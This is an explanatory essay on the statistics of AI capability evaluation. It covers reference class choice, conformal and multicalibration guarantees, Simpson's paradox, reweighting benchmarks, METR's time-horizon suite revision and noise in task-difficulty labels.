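A narrow class contains tasks that resemble the new one, which tends to keep the bias small. A large n_C keeps the variance small, so the class's statistics are reliable. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how much reliability to give up for a narrower class, whereas the formula puts bias and variance on the same scale.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed something similar in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009). According to a University of Kent blog post, Cheng's main tool is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each quantity it has to estimate:

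AIC = 2 × (number of estimated rates) − 2 × log-likelihood

The model with the lowest AIC is preferred. Splitting a group in two adds one rate, and in reasonably large groups it raises the log-likelihood by about z²/2, where z is the observed gap between the two rates in standard errors. The split therefore lowers AIC when z² is greater than 2, which means a gap of more than √2 standard errors. Mean squared error gave the same threshold.

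This makes Reichenbach's rule usable, but it doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because bias is the distance from a target p that may itself depend on the choice of class. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem extends beyond frequentism, which defines probability as the relative frequency in a class. Classical probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how the cases are divided. Logical probability is relative to a body of evidence. Propensities are tendencies of a physical set-up, and the same event can result from set-ups described in different ways. Subjectivists can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent beliefs, but Hájek objects that they then can't explain why probabilities should guide decisions. If they instead require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies.

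Hájek's own answer is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view Smith has no single chance of survival, only a chance given a particular description of him. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which of these chances a person should act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that reinterpreting probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help, because one still has to know which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

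An AI's success probability depends on the set-up, although it looks better defined than Smith's chance of survival because an evaluator can run the same AI at the same task many times. When METR ran five AIs on the same tasks with two software frameworks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the older one. Either framework gives a legitimate success probability, and someone who wants to predict performance in a third has to judge which of the two it resembles more.

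### A three-hour cybersecurity task

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate an AI's success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The benchmark has 200 tasks. Thirty take two to four hours, and only four of those are cybersecurity tasks. In the table, the true rate for cybersecurity tasks of this length is 30%. The last three columns show, in percentage points, how well the observed rate in each class would estimate it.

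| Class | Tasks | True rate | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 200 | 70% | +40 | 3.2 | 40.1 |
| Cybersecurity, any length | 50 | 65% | +35 | 6.7 | 35.6 |
| Any subject, 2–4 h | 30 | 40% | +10 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Cybersecurity, 2–4 h | 4 | 30% | 0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

The best class here ignores the subject. The four cybersecurity tasks alone give an unbiased estimate, but it is so noisy that adding 26 tasks on other subjects improves it. We can't choose between the two classes in the middle of the table by narrowness alone, because neither contains the other. Their results differ because, with these numbers, length affects success much more than subject does.

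But the evaluator doesn't know the true rates. If the other rates stay the same, the thirty tasks are the better choice as long as the true rate on the cybersecurity tasks is between about 22% and 62%. If the AI solves one of the four cybersecurity tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 5% to 70%, so the true rate could easily be below 22% or above 62%. The evaluator would need more three-hour cybersecurity tasks to find out whether the broader class is a good substitute, and with enough of them wouldn't need a substitute.

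Outside evidence can help in choosing which tasks to group together. According to a note for METR on the limits of the time horizon method, AIs' time horizons in maths are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that involve operating a computer visually. A reference class for three-hour software tasks might therefore include three-hour maths tasks, but not tasks that depend on reading a screen.

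*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a legal puzzle in which the classes overlap in the same way. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts pay, as do two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether one classes him as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian. (Taken literally, the numbers imply that Alfred paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, not ten, unless one of them was both.) In a benchmark, totals for the broader classes rarely determine the result for the narrowest class so exactly.

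### Guarantees that assume nothing about the tasks

A more sophisticated method cannot avoid the choice just by learning from the data how success depends on every feature of a task. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method can guarantee useful results of this kind without making assumptions about the data.

In their setting, each case has some features x and a numerical outcome, which for an AI evaluation could be the cost of a run or a graded score. From n past cases, a method has to produce an interval that probably contains the outcome of a new case. All the cases are independent draws from one distribution, about which the method may assume nothing else. Its guarantee can take two forms:

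- marginal coverage: the interval contains the outcome at least 95% of the time, averaged over all new cases;
- conditional coverage: the interval contains the outcome at least 95% of the time for each particular value of x.

Marginal coverage is easy to achieve. In split conformal prediction, the evaluator fits a predictive model to half of the data, records its errors on the other half, and makes the interval wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors. But because this coverage is an average over all cases, the intervals can reach it even if they always fail for one group. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose forecasts are always wrong for patients under 25 but are right often enough for older patients to keep the average on target.

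Conditional coverage would prevent this, but earlier work showed that if no exact value of x ever recurs, a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length. Without further assumptions, even very similar past tasks can't rule out a sudden jump in the outcome at the new task's exact value of x.

Barber and colleagues therefore study a weaker demand, namely 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to lower the overall miss rate from α to αδ, because

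αδ ≥ Pr(miss) ≥ Pr(miss and in the group) ≥ δ × Pr(miss | in the group)

and dividing by δ shows that the miss rate within the group is at most α. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, this means using a 99.5% interval for everyone. Their main theorem is that when the features are continuous, no method can do essentially better than this, so the intervals will usually be too wide to be useful. The difficulty is that "every subgroup" includes contrived ones. One of them could consist of just the cases that the interval misses, plus enough others to make up 10% of the population.

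Success probabilities have the same problem. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean, which is the success probability when the outcome is 0 or 1. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) concludes that nobody can estimate such conditional quantities more accurately than they can predict future samples. With one run per task, a set of tasks that each have a 50% chance of success produces the same kind of data as a random mixture of certain successes and certain failures. Repeated runs distinguish the two for tasks in the benchmark, but not for a task that the AI has never attempted.

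These theorems do not rule out accurate predictions. If success changes gradually with task length, results on two-hour and four-hour tasks are good evidence about three-hour ones. But this gradual change is an assumption about the tasks, and the evaluator should be prepared to defend it.

If the groups are fixed in advance and each has enough data, the evaluator can get a guarantee for each group by applying split conformal prediction within it separately. A 95% interval needs at least 19 recorded errors per group, because with only 18 the chance that a new error exceeds all of them is one in 19, which is more than 5%. On SWE-bench Verified, half of the 42 one-to-four-hour tasks would be just enough, but the three tasks over four hours would be too few.

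The groups on the list may overlap, but a richer list requires more data. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of tasks from which the groups can pick out every subset. Groups defined by a range of human time have a VC dimension of 2, since no range can include the shortest and longest of three tasks but exclude the one in between. Useful intervals are possible if the dimension is far below δn/(log n)². If it is above about 2n, the guarantee is again no better than the crude solution.

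Multicalibration is a related guarantee for predicted probabilities. A statistical model's predictions are consistent with a class C if their average over C matches the actual success rate there:

E[prediction | C] ≈ E[success | C]

Multicalibration requires the average prediction to match the observed success rate in every class on a list. In its full form, it also requires this match among tasks in each class that received the same prediction. A forecast for a two-to-four-hour cybersecurity task could then agree with the results for both two-to-four-hour tasks and cybersecurity tasks.

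Two statistical models can pass all these checks and still disagree about many tasks. Roth and Tolbert propose grouping the tasks for which one model predicts a much higher success rate than the other into a new reference class. The actual results on those tasks must contradict at least one of the models, which the evaluator can then correct. Repeating this prevents two equally well-supported models from disagreeing widely over a large share of tasks. Roth and Tolbert accept that it doesn't settle the probability for any single task. The method also needs more data than many AI benchmarks have. If two models differ by 20 points on 5% of METR's 228 tasks, the new class contains about 11 tasks, and the observed success rate on them can have a standard error of 15 points.

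### Simpson's paradox

An overall score can favour one AI even though another does better in every group. Suppose two AIs have each attempted 100 tasks, but not the same ones:

| | Easy | Hard | Pooled score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78% | 60% |
| B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51% | 67.5% |

B is ahead on both easy and hard tasks, but A leads by 27 points overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because 80% of A's tasks were easy, compared with 20% of B's.

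The 27-point difference has two parts, one from success rates and one from the mix of tasks. Averaged over the two AIs, easy and hard tasks each make up half of the total. A's success rate is 5 points lower on easy tasks and 10 points lower on hard ones, so with these weights its success rates lower its overall result by 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points relative to B's. The average success rate of the two AIs is 92.5% on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, and A's share of easy tasks is 60 points larger, so the mix raises A's relative result by 0.6 × (92.5 − 35) = 34.5 points. The two parts add up to −7.5 + 34.5 = 27 points.

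If we treat the same figures as data from two small evaluations, they also show why the wrong comparison can be so persuasive. A's pooled lead is more than four times its standard error, which looks conclusive, but the lead mostly reflects which tasks each AI received. B's lead of 7.5 points at equal weights has a standard error of about 6.5, so it could well be due to chance.

If B leads in both difficulty groups, it also leads overall as long as both AIs' scores are averaged with the same weights, whatever those weights are. A reversal therefore can't happen when two AIs attempt the same benchmark in full. It can happen when some runs are missing, when users decide which AI gets which job, or when the tasks change between evaluations.

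Splitting the results by difficulty doesn't always reveal the better AI. If B's hard tasks came from easier subjects than A's, a further split by subject could put A ahead again. The evaluator can't determine from the arithmetic when to stop splitting, so they must choose the groups using knowledge of what makes tasks hard. They should also choose them before seeing the results, since groups built from the AIs' own successes and failures introduce new biases.

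### Reweighting to a stated mix of tasks

Post-stratification replaces the benchmark's weights with those of a population that the evaluator cares about. If group k makes up a share Wₖ of that population, the reweighted score is

S_post = W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + W₃S₃ + …

which is the same as giving each task in group k a weight of Wₖ/nₖ instead of 1/n.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash tie on SWE-bench Verified, but a software company might have a different mix of work, with 20% of jobs under 15 minutes, 40% between 15 minutes and an hour, and 40% between one and four hours. For that company, the reweighted scores are

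Claude Sonnet 5: 0.2 × 84% + 0.4 × 77% + 0.4 × 76% = 78%

Gemini 3.6 Flash: 0.2 × 87% + 0.4 × 79% + 0.4 × 50% = 69%

The tie has become a nine-point gap. But the new scores are less precise, because 42 tasks now account for 40% of the weight. Gemini 3.6 Flash's standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.3 points.

Without a stated population, a pooled score may have no clear meaning. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, examined a 2,000-sentence test set for a word list that detects expressions of grievance. The list had flagged half of the sentences. The other half were labelled "random", but the list had given them all scores close to zero. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the list's performance was 0.686 on the first half, 0.500 on the second and 0.642 on the whole set. Tian and Rizoiu argue that a pooled score over such an arbitrary mixture doesn't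 estimate any well-defined quantity, and recommend reporting population figures only from a true random sample or after reweighting to a stated population.

Post-stratification can't correct for a group that has no tasks in the benchmark. If a fifth of a company's jobs take more than four hours and the benchmark has no such tasks, there is no Sₖ to multiply by 0.2. The true rate for those jobs could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the company's overall rate stays uncertain by 20 points, even with a million shorter tasks. An evaluator could drop the group and scale up the other weights, but that assumes the AI does as well on the longest jobs as it does on shorter ones on average. A fitted curve can give a less crude estimate for the longest jobs, but that estimate then depends on the shape of the curve.

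A nearly empty group is only a little better than an empty one. If the group over four hours on SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.2, changing the result on one of its three tasks would move the score by 6.7 points, 33 times as much as it does now.

Reweighting also doesn't correct for differences between the company's work and the benchmark within a group. If the company's two-hour jobs are harder for an AI than the benchmark's two-hour tasks, the reweighted score will be too high, no matter how carefully the company has measured its mix of work.

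### METR's change from suite 1.0 to 1.1

METR's revision of its task suite shows how the choice of tasks can affect a widely quoted trend. Since 2024, the time horizon of leading AIs has doubled every 109 days according to suite 1.0, but every 89 days according to suite 1.1. Over a year, the first rate means about 10-fold growth and the second about 17-fold. For the period since 2023, the revision reduced the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days.

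The revision reduced the estimates for older AIs and increased those for newer ones. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. The gap between that version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 grew from about five doublings to six and a half, although neither AI had changed.

The slight shift in difficulty that METR suspects is a plausible cause, but METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 AIs, so the trends are based on different sets of AIs. It switched to new software for running the evaluations too, although its tests suggest this had a fairly small effect.

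METR's method already takes the length of each task into account, so merely adding more long tasks should make little difference if the fitted curve has the right shape. But if the new tasks are easier or harder for an AI than old tasks of the same length, reweighting the new suite to match the old mix of lengths would not recover the old trend.

The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is still within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, this is less reassuring than it seems. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but suite 1.1 kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, some of them revised. With so much overlap, the two estimates should be closer together than the interval implies.

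The revision made the estimates for recent AIs more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR considers this worth a slight change in the quantity it measures, which seems reasonable for judging the latest AIs. But tests of whether progress has sped up should compare results on the same tasks throughout, rather than an old figure from suite 1.0 with a new one from suite 1.1.

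### Benchmark tasks and real work

A benchmark can also differ so much from a workplace that no choice of weights makes its results representative of the work done there. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results tell us almost nothing about whether AIs will replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin draws on METR's own published list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks at work often depend on other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

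The note for METR on the method's limits accepts much of this. Its author says that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that AIs can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, so there may be selection bias even when developers try to be fair. Automatic scoring probably makes the results too optimistic, because AI companies can train on any kind of task that a program can grade. The author still defends the long-run trend, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor would change the level but not the growth rate.

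A more direct test is now possible with company data. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 post by Naam, compares benchmark results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AIs. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which AIs succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates would predict, and concludes that the benchmarks are badly misleading about both current capability and its growth.

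The size of this gap depends on several choices. The benchmark-based figures are estimates from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles for every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The longest 80% horizon on METR's own chart, as Naam reads it, is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times the OpenAI figure. Some of the remaining gap comes from how human time is measured, because, as Naam acknowledges, an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than the people METR times.

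The level of success matters even more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two groups of research tasks in March and October. The horizons in the last two columns come from a logistic curve through each pair of rates, with each rate placed at the geometric midpoint of its group's range of task lengths.

| | 2–4 h | 4–8 h | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
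| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 h | 16 min |

These horizons are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve extends far below two hours. But they suggest that OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, whereas the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's pessimistic reading is therefore closer to the truth for someone who needs work done dependably without supervision, while the benchmark trend is a better guide for someone who can check the results and discard the failures.

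The choice of reference class also changes estimates made from company data. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its AIs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A three-hour job at OpenAI has a 46% chance of success when classified by length, but anything from 25% to 79% when classified by kind of work.

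Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes in this choice may explain part of the improvement. In an extreme case, the two-to-four-hour tasks might have been entirely writing serving code in March but 39% monitoring by October. At the success rates above, that shift alone would have raised the average from 25% to 46%. The real shift was surely smaller, and at least some of the rise probably came from improvement in the AIs. To measure how much, OpenAI would have to hold the mix of work fixed within each range of task lengths.

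Other evidence from inside a company suggests that benchmark progress carries over somewhat to real work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to the use of AI. This is only indirect evidence against Naam, because the index is built from benchmarks. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

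METR has since broadened its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations from November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one of them, AIs had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The older suite had no tasks of this kind, so reweighting its results could not have revealed this weakness.

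## Measuring the difficulty of a task

The difficulty labels in the earlier examples come from several sources. Annotators estimated how long SWE-bench Verified tasks would take, METR timed professionals on most of its tasks, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses the results of human contestants. These labels measure different things, and all of them contain errors. An evaluator who splits results by difficulty needs to know whether the labels reflect what is hard for an AI and how many tasks are in the wrong group.

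### Kinds of difficulty measure

Evaluators use six main kinds of measure.

| Measure | Whose difficulty | Exists before any AI is tested? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Skilled people who can do the task | Yes | High, and rises with task length |
| Expert label or tier | People in general, as an expert imagines them | Yes | Low |
| Human solve rate | The people who attempted the task | Yes | High, unless contest or exam records exist |
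| AI solve rate | The AIs in the sample | No | Low if results are public |
| Item response theory | The test takers in the sample, usually AIs | No | Low per task, but needs many AIs' results |
| Number of steps | Nobody in particular | Yes | Almost nothing for generated puzzles |

Human time and human solve rates can rank the same tasks differently. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a few minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, gave this example in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* and worried that human time compresses the range of difficulty. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. In 2025, AIs could answer olympiad questions that very few people can, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder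 than booking a flight. Task length might explain that pattern, but solve rates would not.

Rein's intuition is that human time stands in for something like the number of actions a task requires. An evaluator can count the steps directly for some tasks, such as puzzles generated by a program that can record how many moves each solution takes. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step puzzle 37% of the time. But Rein considers the number of actions very hard to define for open-ended work. One of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. This task depends more on knowing the right attack than on carrying out many steps, so it would probably seem easier if difficulty were measured by actions instead of human time.

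How long a task takes also depends on who does it. According to Rein, a short script to process a small data file might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one 15 to 30. If a benchmark divides its tasks at ten minutes, this task could fall in either group, depending on who was timed. METR looks for people who would plausibly do such work in their jobs, but these people start each task unfamiliar with the particular project.

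Timing people becomes very expensive for long tasks. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing each of 50 new 32-hour tasks twice would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Expert estimates are much cheaper, so they are common for long or varied work. GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, uses experts' self-reported times, which reviewers then checked (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are also based on estimated human hours.

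Difficulty labels that take little effort to collect can change the conclusions. When METR repeated its time horizon analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was shorter than on its own task suite. METR suspected that the annotators' time estimates caused the gap, rather than a real difference in progress.

### Difficulty estimated from AI results

The AI solve rate is the share of AIs, or of their runs, that succeed at a task. It measures difficulty for AIs directly, but it depends on which AIs are in the sample. A task that 30% of last year's AIs solved may be trivial for this year's.

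Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the task from the test takers. In a common version, the probability p that an AI succeeds at a task satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability of the AI − difficulty of the task)

An AI whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The task's discrimination, a, measures how sharply the task separates stronger AIs from weaker ones. With a = 1, the chance of success rises to 73% if the AI's ability exceeds the difficulty by one unit, and to 88% if it exceeds it by two. The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so the AIs needn't all have attempted the same tasks.

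The resulting difficulties have no natural unit, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes calibrating them against known human times, so that AI results on a new benchmark can predict how long its tasks would take people. This would remove the need to time people on the new tasks, but it works only if the estimated difficulties relate to human times in the same way on both benchmarks.

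Another drawback is that the results alone give no finite difficulty estimate for a task that no AI has solved, because raising the estimate always fits the failures better. Nguyen and Fithian avoid this in their analysis of METR's 228 tasks by starting from the difficulty that each task's human time suggests, then updating on the results of 26 AIs. Their estimate for an unsolved task therefore still relies heavily on human time. An evaluator who wants to group tasks by difficulty for a new AI should also leave that AI's results out of the difficulty estimates, since otherwise its failures help to define which tasks count as hard.

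A single number may not be enough to describe a task's difficulty. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), estimates several dimensions of ability. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 AIs on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. The fitted model correctly predicted success or failure on unseen questions 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a forecast based only on the AI's overall score on the benchmark.

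BBQ is a benchmark that tests whether AIs rely on social stereotypes, but its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the general reasoning dimension and almost none with the safety dimension. If an evaluator sorted BBQ questions by AI solve rate, the "hard" group might mostly contain questions that are hard to follow, rather than questions likely to elicit stereotypes. Ai2 cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all 100 AIs date from March 2025 or earlier.

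### How far human and AI difficulty agree

Recent studies mostly find that tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for AIs too, but the link varies a lot by domain and can be very weak.

*The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and AIs on 200 Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments per puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized AI, solved 18% of the puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong. Its success rate rose steadily with the number of correct judgments, reaching 47% when all three were correct. The pattern was less regular for smaller AIs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong, and manual inspection revealed no single reason for its success.

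Some of those 43 puzzles were probably not very hard. Even if half of all people can solve a puzzle, a group of three will all miss it one time in eight, so a human solve rate based on only three judgments is a noisy label. But that noise alone seems unlikely to account for such a high score, and people's failure to solve a puzzle is clearly a poor guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol can't do.

Human difficulty labels can remain just as useful for splitting results when an AI does much better than people, provided the order of difficulty is the same for both. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compares people and AIs on several kinds of difficult sentence, looking at both accuracy and order of difficulty. The larger AIs were closest to human accuracy on garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong first interpretation. On other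 structures, part of the gap in accuracy arose because the strongest AIs outperformed people.

In some areas, the order of difficulty doesn't carry over from humans to AIs either. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) is a meta-analysis of studies in which AIs grade short written answers. It finds no reliable relation between how well human graders agree with each other on an item and how well AIs agree with the human grades. This evidence is limited, because the estimate has wide uncertainty and graders can disagree over an ambiguous question that isn't difficult in any other sense. Still, it is a good reason to check whether human disagreement tracks AI difficulty before using it as a label.

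An AI's estimates of how difficult a task is for humans may be inaccurate. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested such estimates on exam questions and found that GPT-5's had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual difficulty for students. The older GPT-4.1 did somewhat better, at 0.44. The AIs' estimates agreed more with one another than with the student data, so an evaluator can't validate one AI's labels by comparing them with a second AI's.

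On METR's software tasks, the link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI is strong overall, but Nguyen and Fithian find that it nearly disappears among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. They also cite low correlations between human time and AI success in other fields, which METR found on video understanding tasks and other researchers found on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time is thus a reasonable way to group software tasks, but evaluators should test it before using it in another field.

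### Tasks in the wrong group

A difficulty label can put a task in the wrong group because human difficulty was measured badly or because it predicts AI difficulty poorly. Both errors make the groups more alike.

Suppose each task in the benchmark of 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks has a 20% chance of being mislabelled into each neighbouring group. The AI's true success rates are again 90%, 60% and 20%. On average, the labelled groups are as follows.

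| Label | Tasks it really contains | Success rate under this label | True rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (54) | 48 easy, 6 medium | 87% | 90% |
| Medium (32) | 12 easy, 18 medium, 2 hard | 69% | 60% |
| Hard (14) | 6 medium, 8 hard | 37% | 20% |

The gap between easy and hard tasks has shrunk from 70 points to 50. The hard group is affected most because it is small and the medium group next to it is larger. Only two of its ten tasks move out, but six of the thirty medium tasks move in and make up over 40% of the new group.

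More runs, or more tasks labelled in the same way, would not remove this bias. The typical error for hard tasks rises from 13 to 21 points. Mislabelling also weakens the case for splitting tasks into many difficulty groups, because it reduces the true difference between neighbouring groups but not the noise in their rates.

If the evaluator knows how often the labels are wrong, they can correct for it. Let h be the true rate on hard tasks, and suppose that the medium rate of 60% is known. The group labelled hard has a success rate of

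(8h + 6 × 0.60) / 14 = 0.371

which gives h = 0.20. But each point of error in the observed rate now becomes 14/8 = 1.75 points of error in h, so the standard error rises from 13 to 23 points. On a benchmark this small, the corrected estimate is slightly worse than the uncorrected one. With ten times as many tasks, it would have a typical error of about 7 points, compared with almost 18 without the correction.

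### METR's analysis of noisy task lengths

In March 2026, METR estimated the error in its own task lengths. It compared the times of different people who had completed the same task. It also compared expert estimates, made before anyone had completed the task, with later timings. It estimated that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

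METR treats these errors as multiplicative. On a natural-log scale, their standard deviation is 0.78 for a single timing, 0.78/√n for the geometric mean of n timings, and 1.05 for an expert estimate. The table uses these figures to show how often a task would get the right label, assuming that its true length is in the middle of its group on a log scale and that the errors are normally distributed on that scale.

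| Source of the label | 80% of labels are within a factor of | Correct label, 2–4 h group | Correct label, 2–8 h group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 3.8 | 26% | 49% |
| One timing | 2.7 | 34% | 63% |
| Four timings | 1.6 | 63% | 92% |

Groups that cover a single doubling of human time are therefore too narrow for expert estimates. If OpenAI's estimates are about as noisy as METR's, only around a quarter of the tasks that really take three hours fall in its two-to-four-hour group. In that case, the real difference in success between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour tasks is probably larger than the 11 points OpenAI reports for October.

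Noise also makes the longest labels too long on average. Most suites have more tasks of moderate length than very long ones, so a label of 16 hours will often belong to a shorter task with an exaggerated estimate. Suppose that true lengths are centred on one hour and have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, which puts about two thirds of them between 13 minutes and four and a half hours. The typical true length of a task labelled 16 hours is then

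16ʳ hours, where r = 1.5² / (1.5² + noise²)

The typical true length is only 6.4 hours when the label is an expert estimate (r = 0.67), compared with about 13 hours when it is the mean of four timings (r = 0.94). Most of METR's tasks of eight hours or more have only an expert estimate, so its longest labels are probably among the most exaggerated.

These errors affect time horizons in two ways. When tasks of moderate length are labeled as long, a strong AI solves some of them and appears better at very long tasks than it is, which raises its 50% horizon. When long tasks are labeled as short, the AI fails some supposedly short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon. METR's published intervals don't account for this source of error.

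METR tried to remove the effect with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). Because the noise in the labels can't be removed directly, this method adds more noise, measures how the results change, and extrapolates back to zero noise.

1. Start from the estimated noise in each label. METR assumed no noise for the tasks that take people a few seconds, since they hardly affect the result.
2. Multiply each task length by a further random error, with λ times the variance of the noise it already has. METR created 200 such datasets for each value of λ.
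3. Calculate the AI's time horizon on every dataset.
4. Fit a curve to show how the horizon grows with added noise: horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(βλ).
5. Extend the curve back to λ = −1. The total noise is (1 + λ) times the original amount, so this is the point at which there would be none. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−β).

The correction lowered the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI that had the longest 50% horizon at the time, by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. It follows that β is about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average. The 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. For AIs before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon, presumably because their horizons were well within the suite's range.

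The corrected figure is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the labels already contain increased Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. The last step also extends the curve into a region with no data, where a differently shaped curve could give a different answer. Overall, METR judges that a correction might reduce the 50% horizons of leading AIs by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

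A simpler check is to cap every task length at eight hours. METR believes that several tasks truly take at least that long, so the cap should correct some of the worst overestimates without underestimating those tasks by much. It lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours. Large overestimates on the longest tasks therefore can't be the main reason for the long horizons. But the cap doesn't correct errors such as labelling a two-hour task as six hours, so the total effect of the noise could well be larger.

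Even a 36% reduction is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally, partly because the long tasks so often lack measured times. Adding more tasks with the same kind of labels would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias from noisy labels.

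### Failed human attempts

METR calculates human time from successful attempts only. If two people finish a task in two and three hours while two others give up after five, the geometric mean of the successes is √(2 × 3) = 2.4 hours. The two who gave up would each have needed more than five hours, so the geometric mean for all four would have been more than (2 × 3 × 5 × 5)^(1/4) = 3.5 hours.

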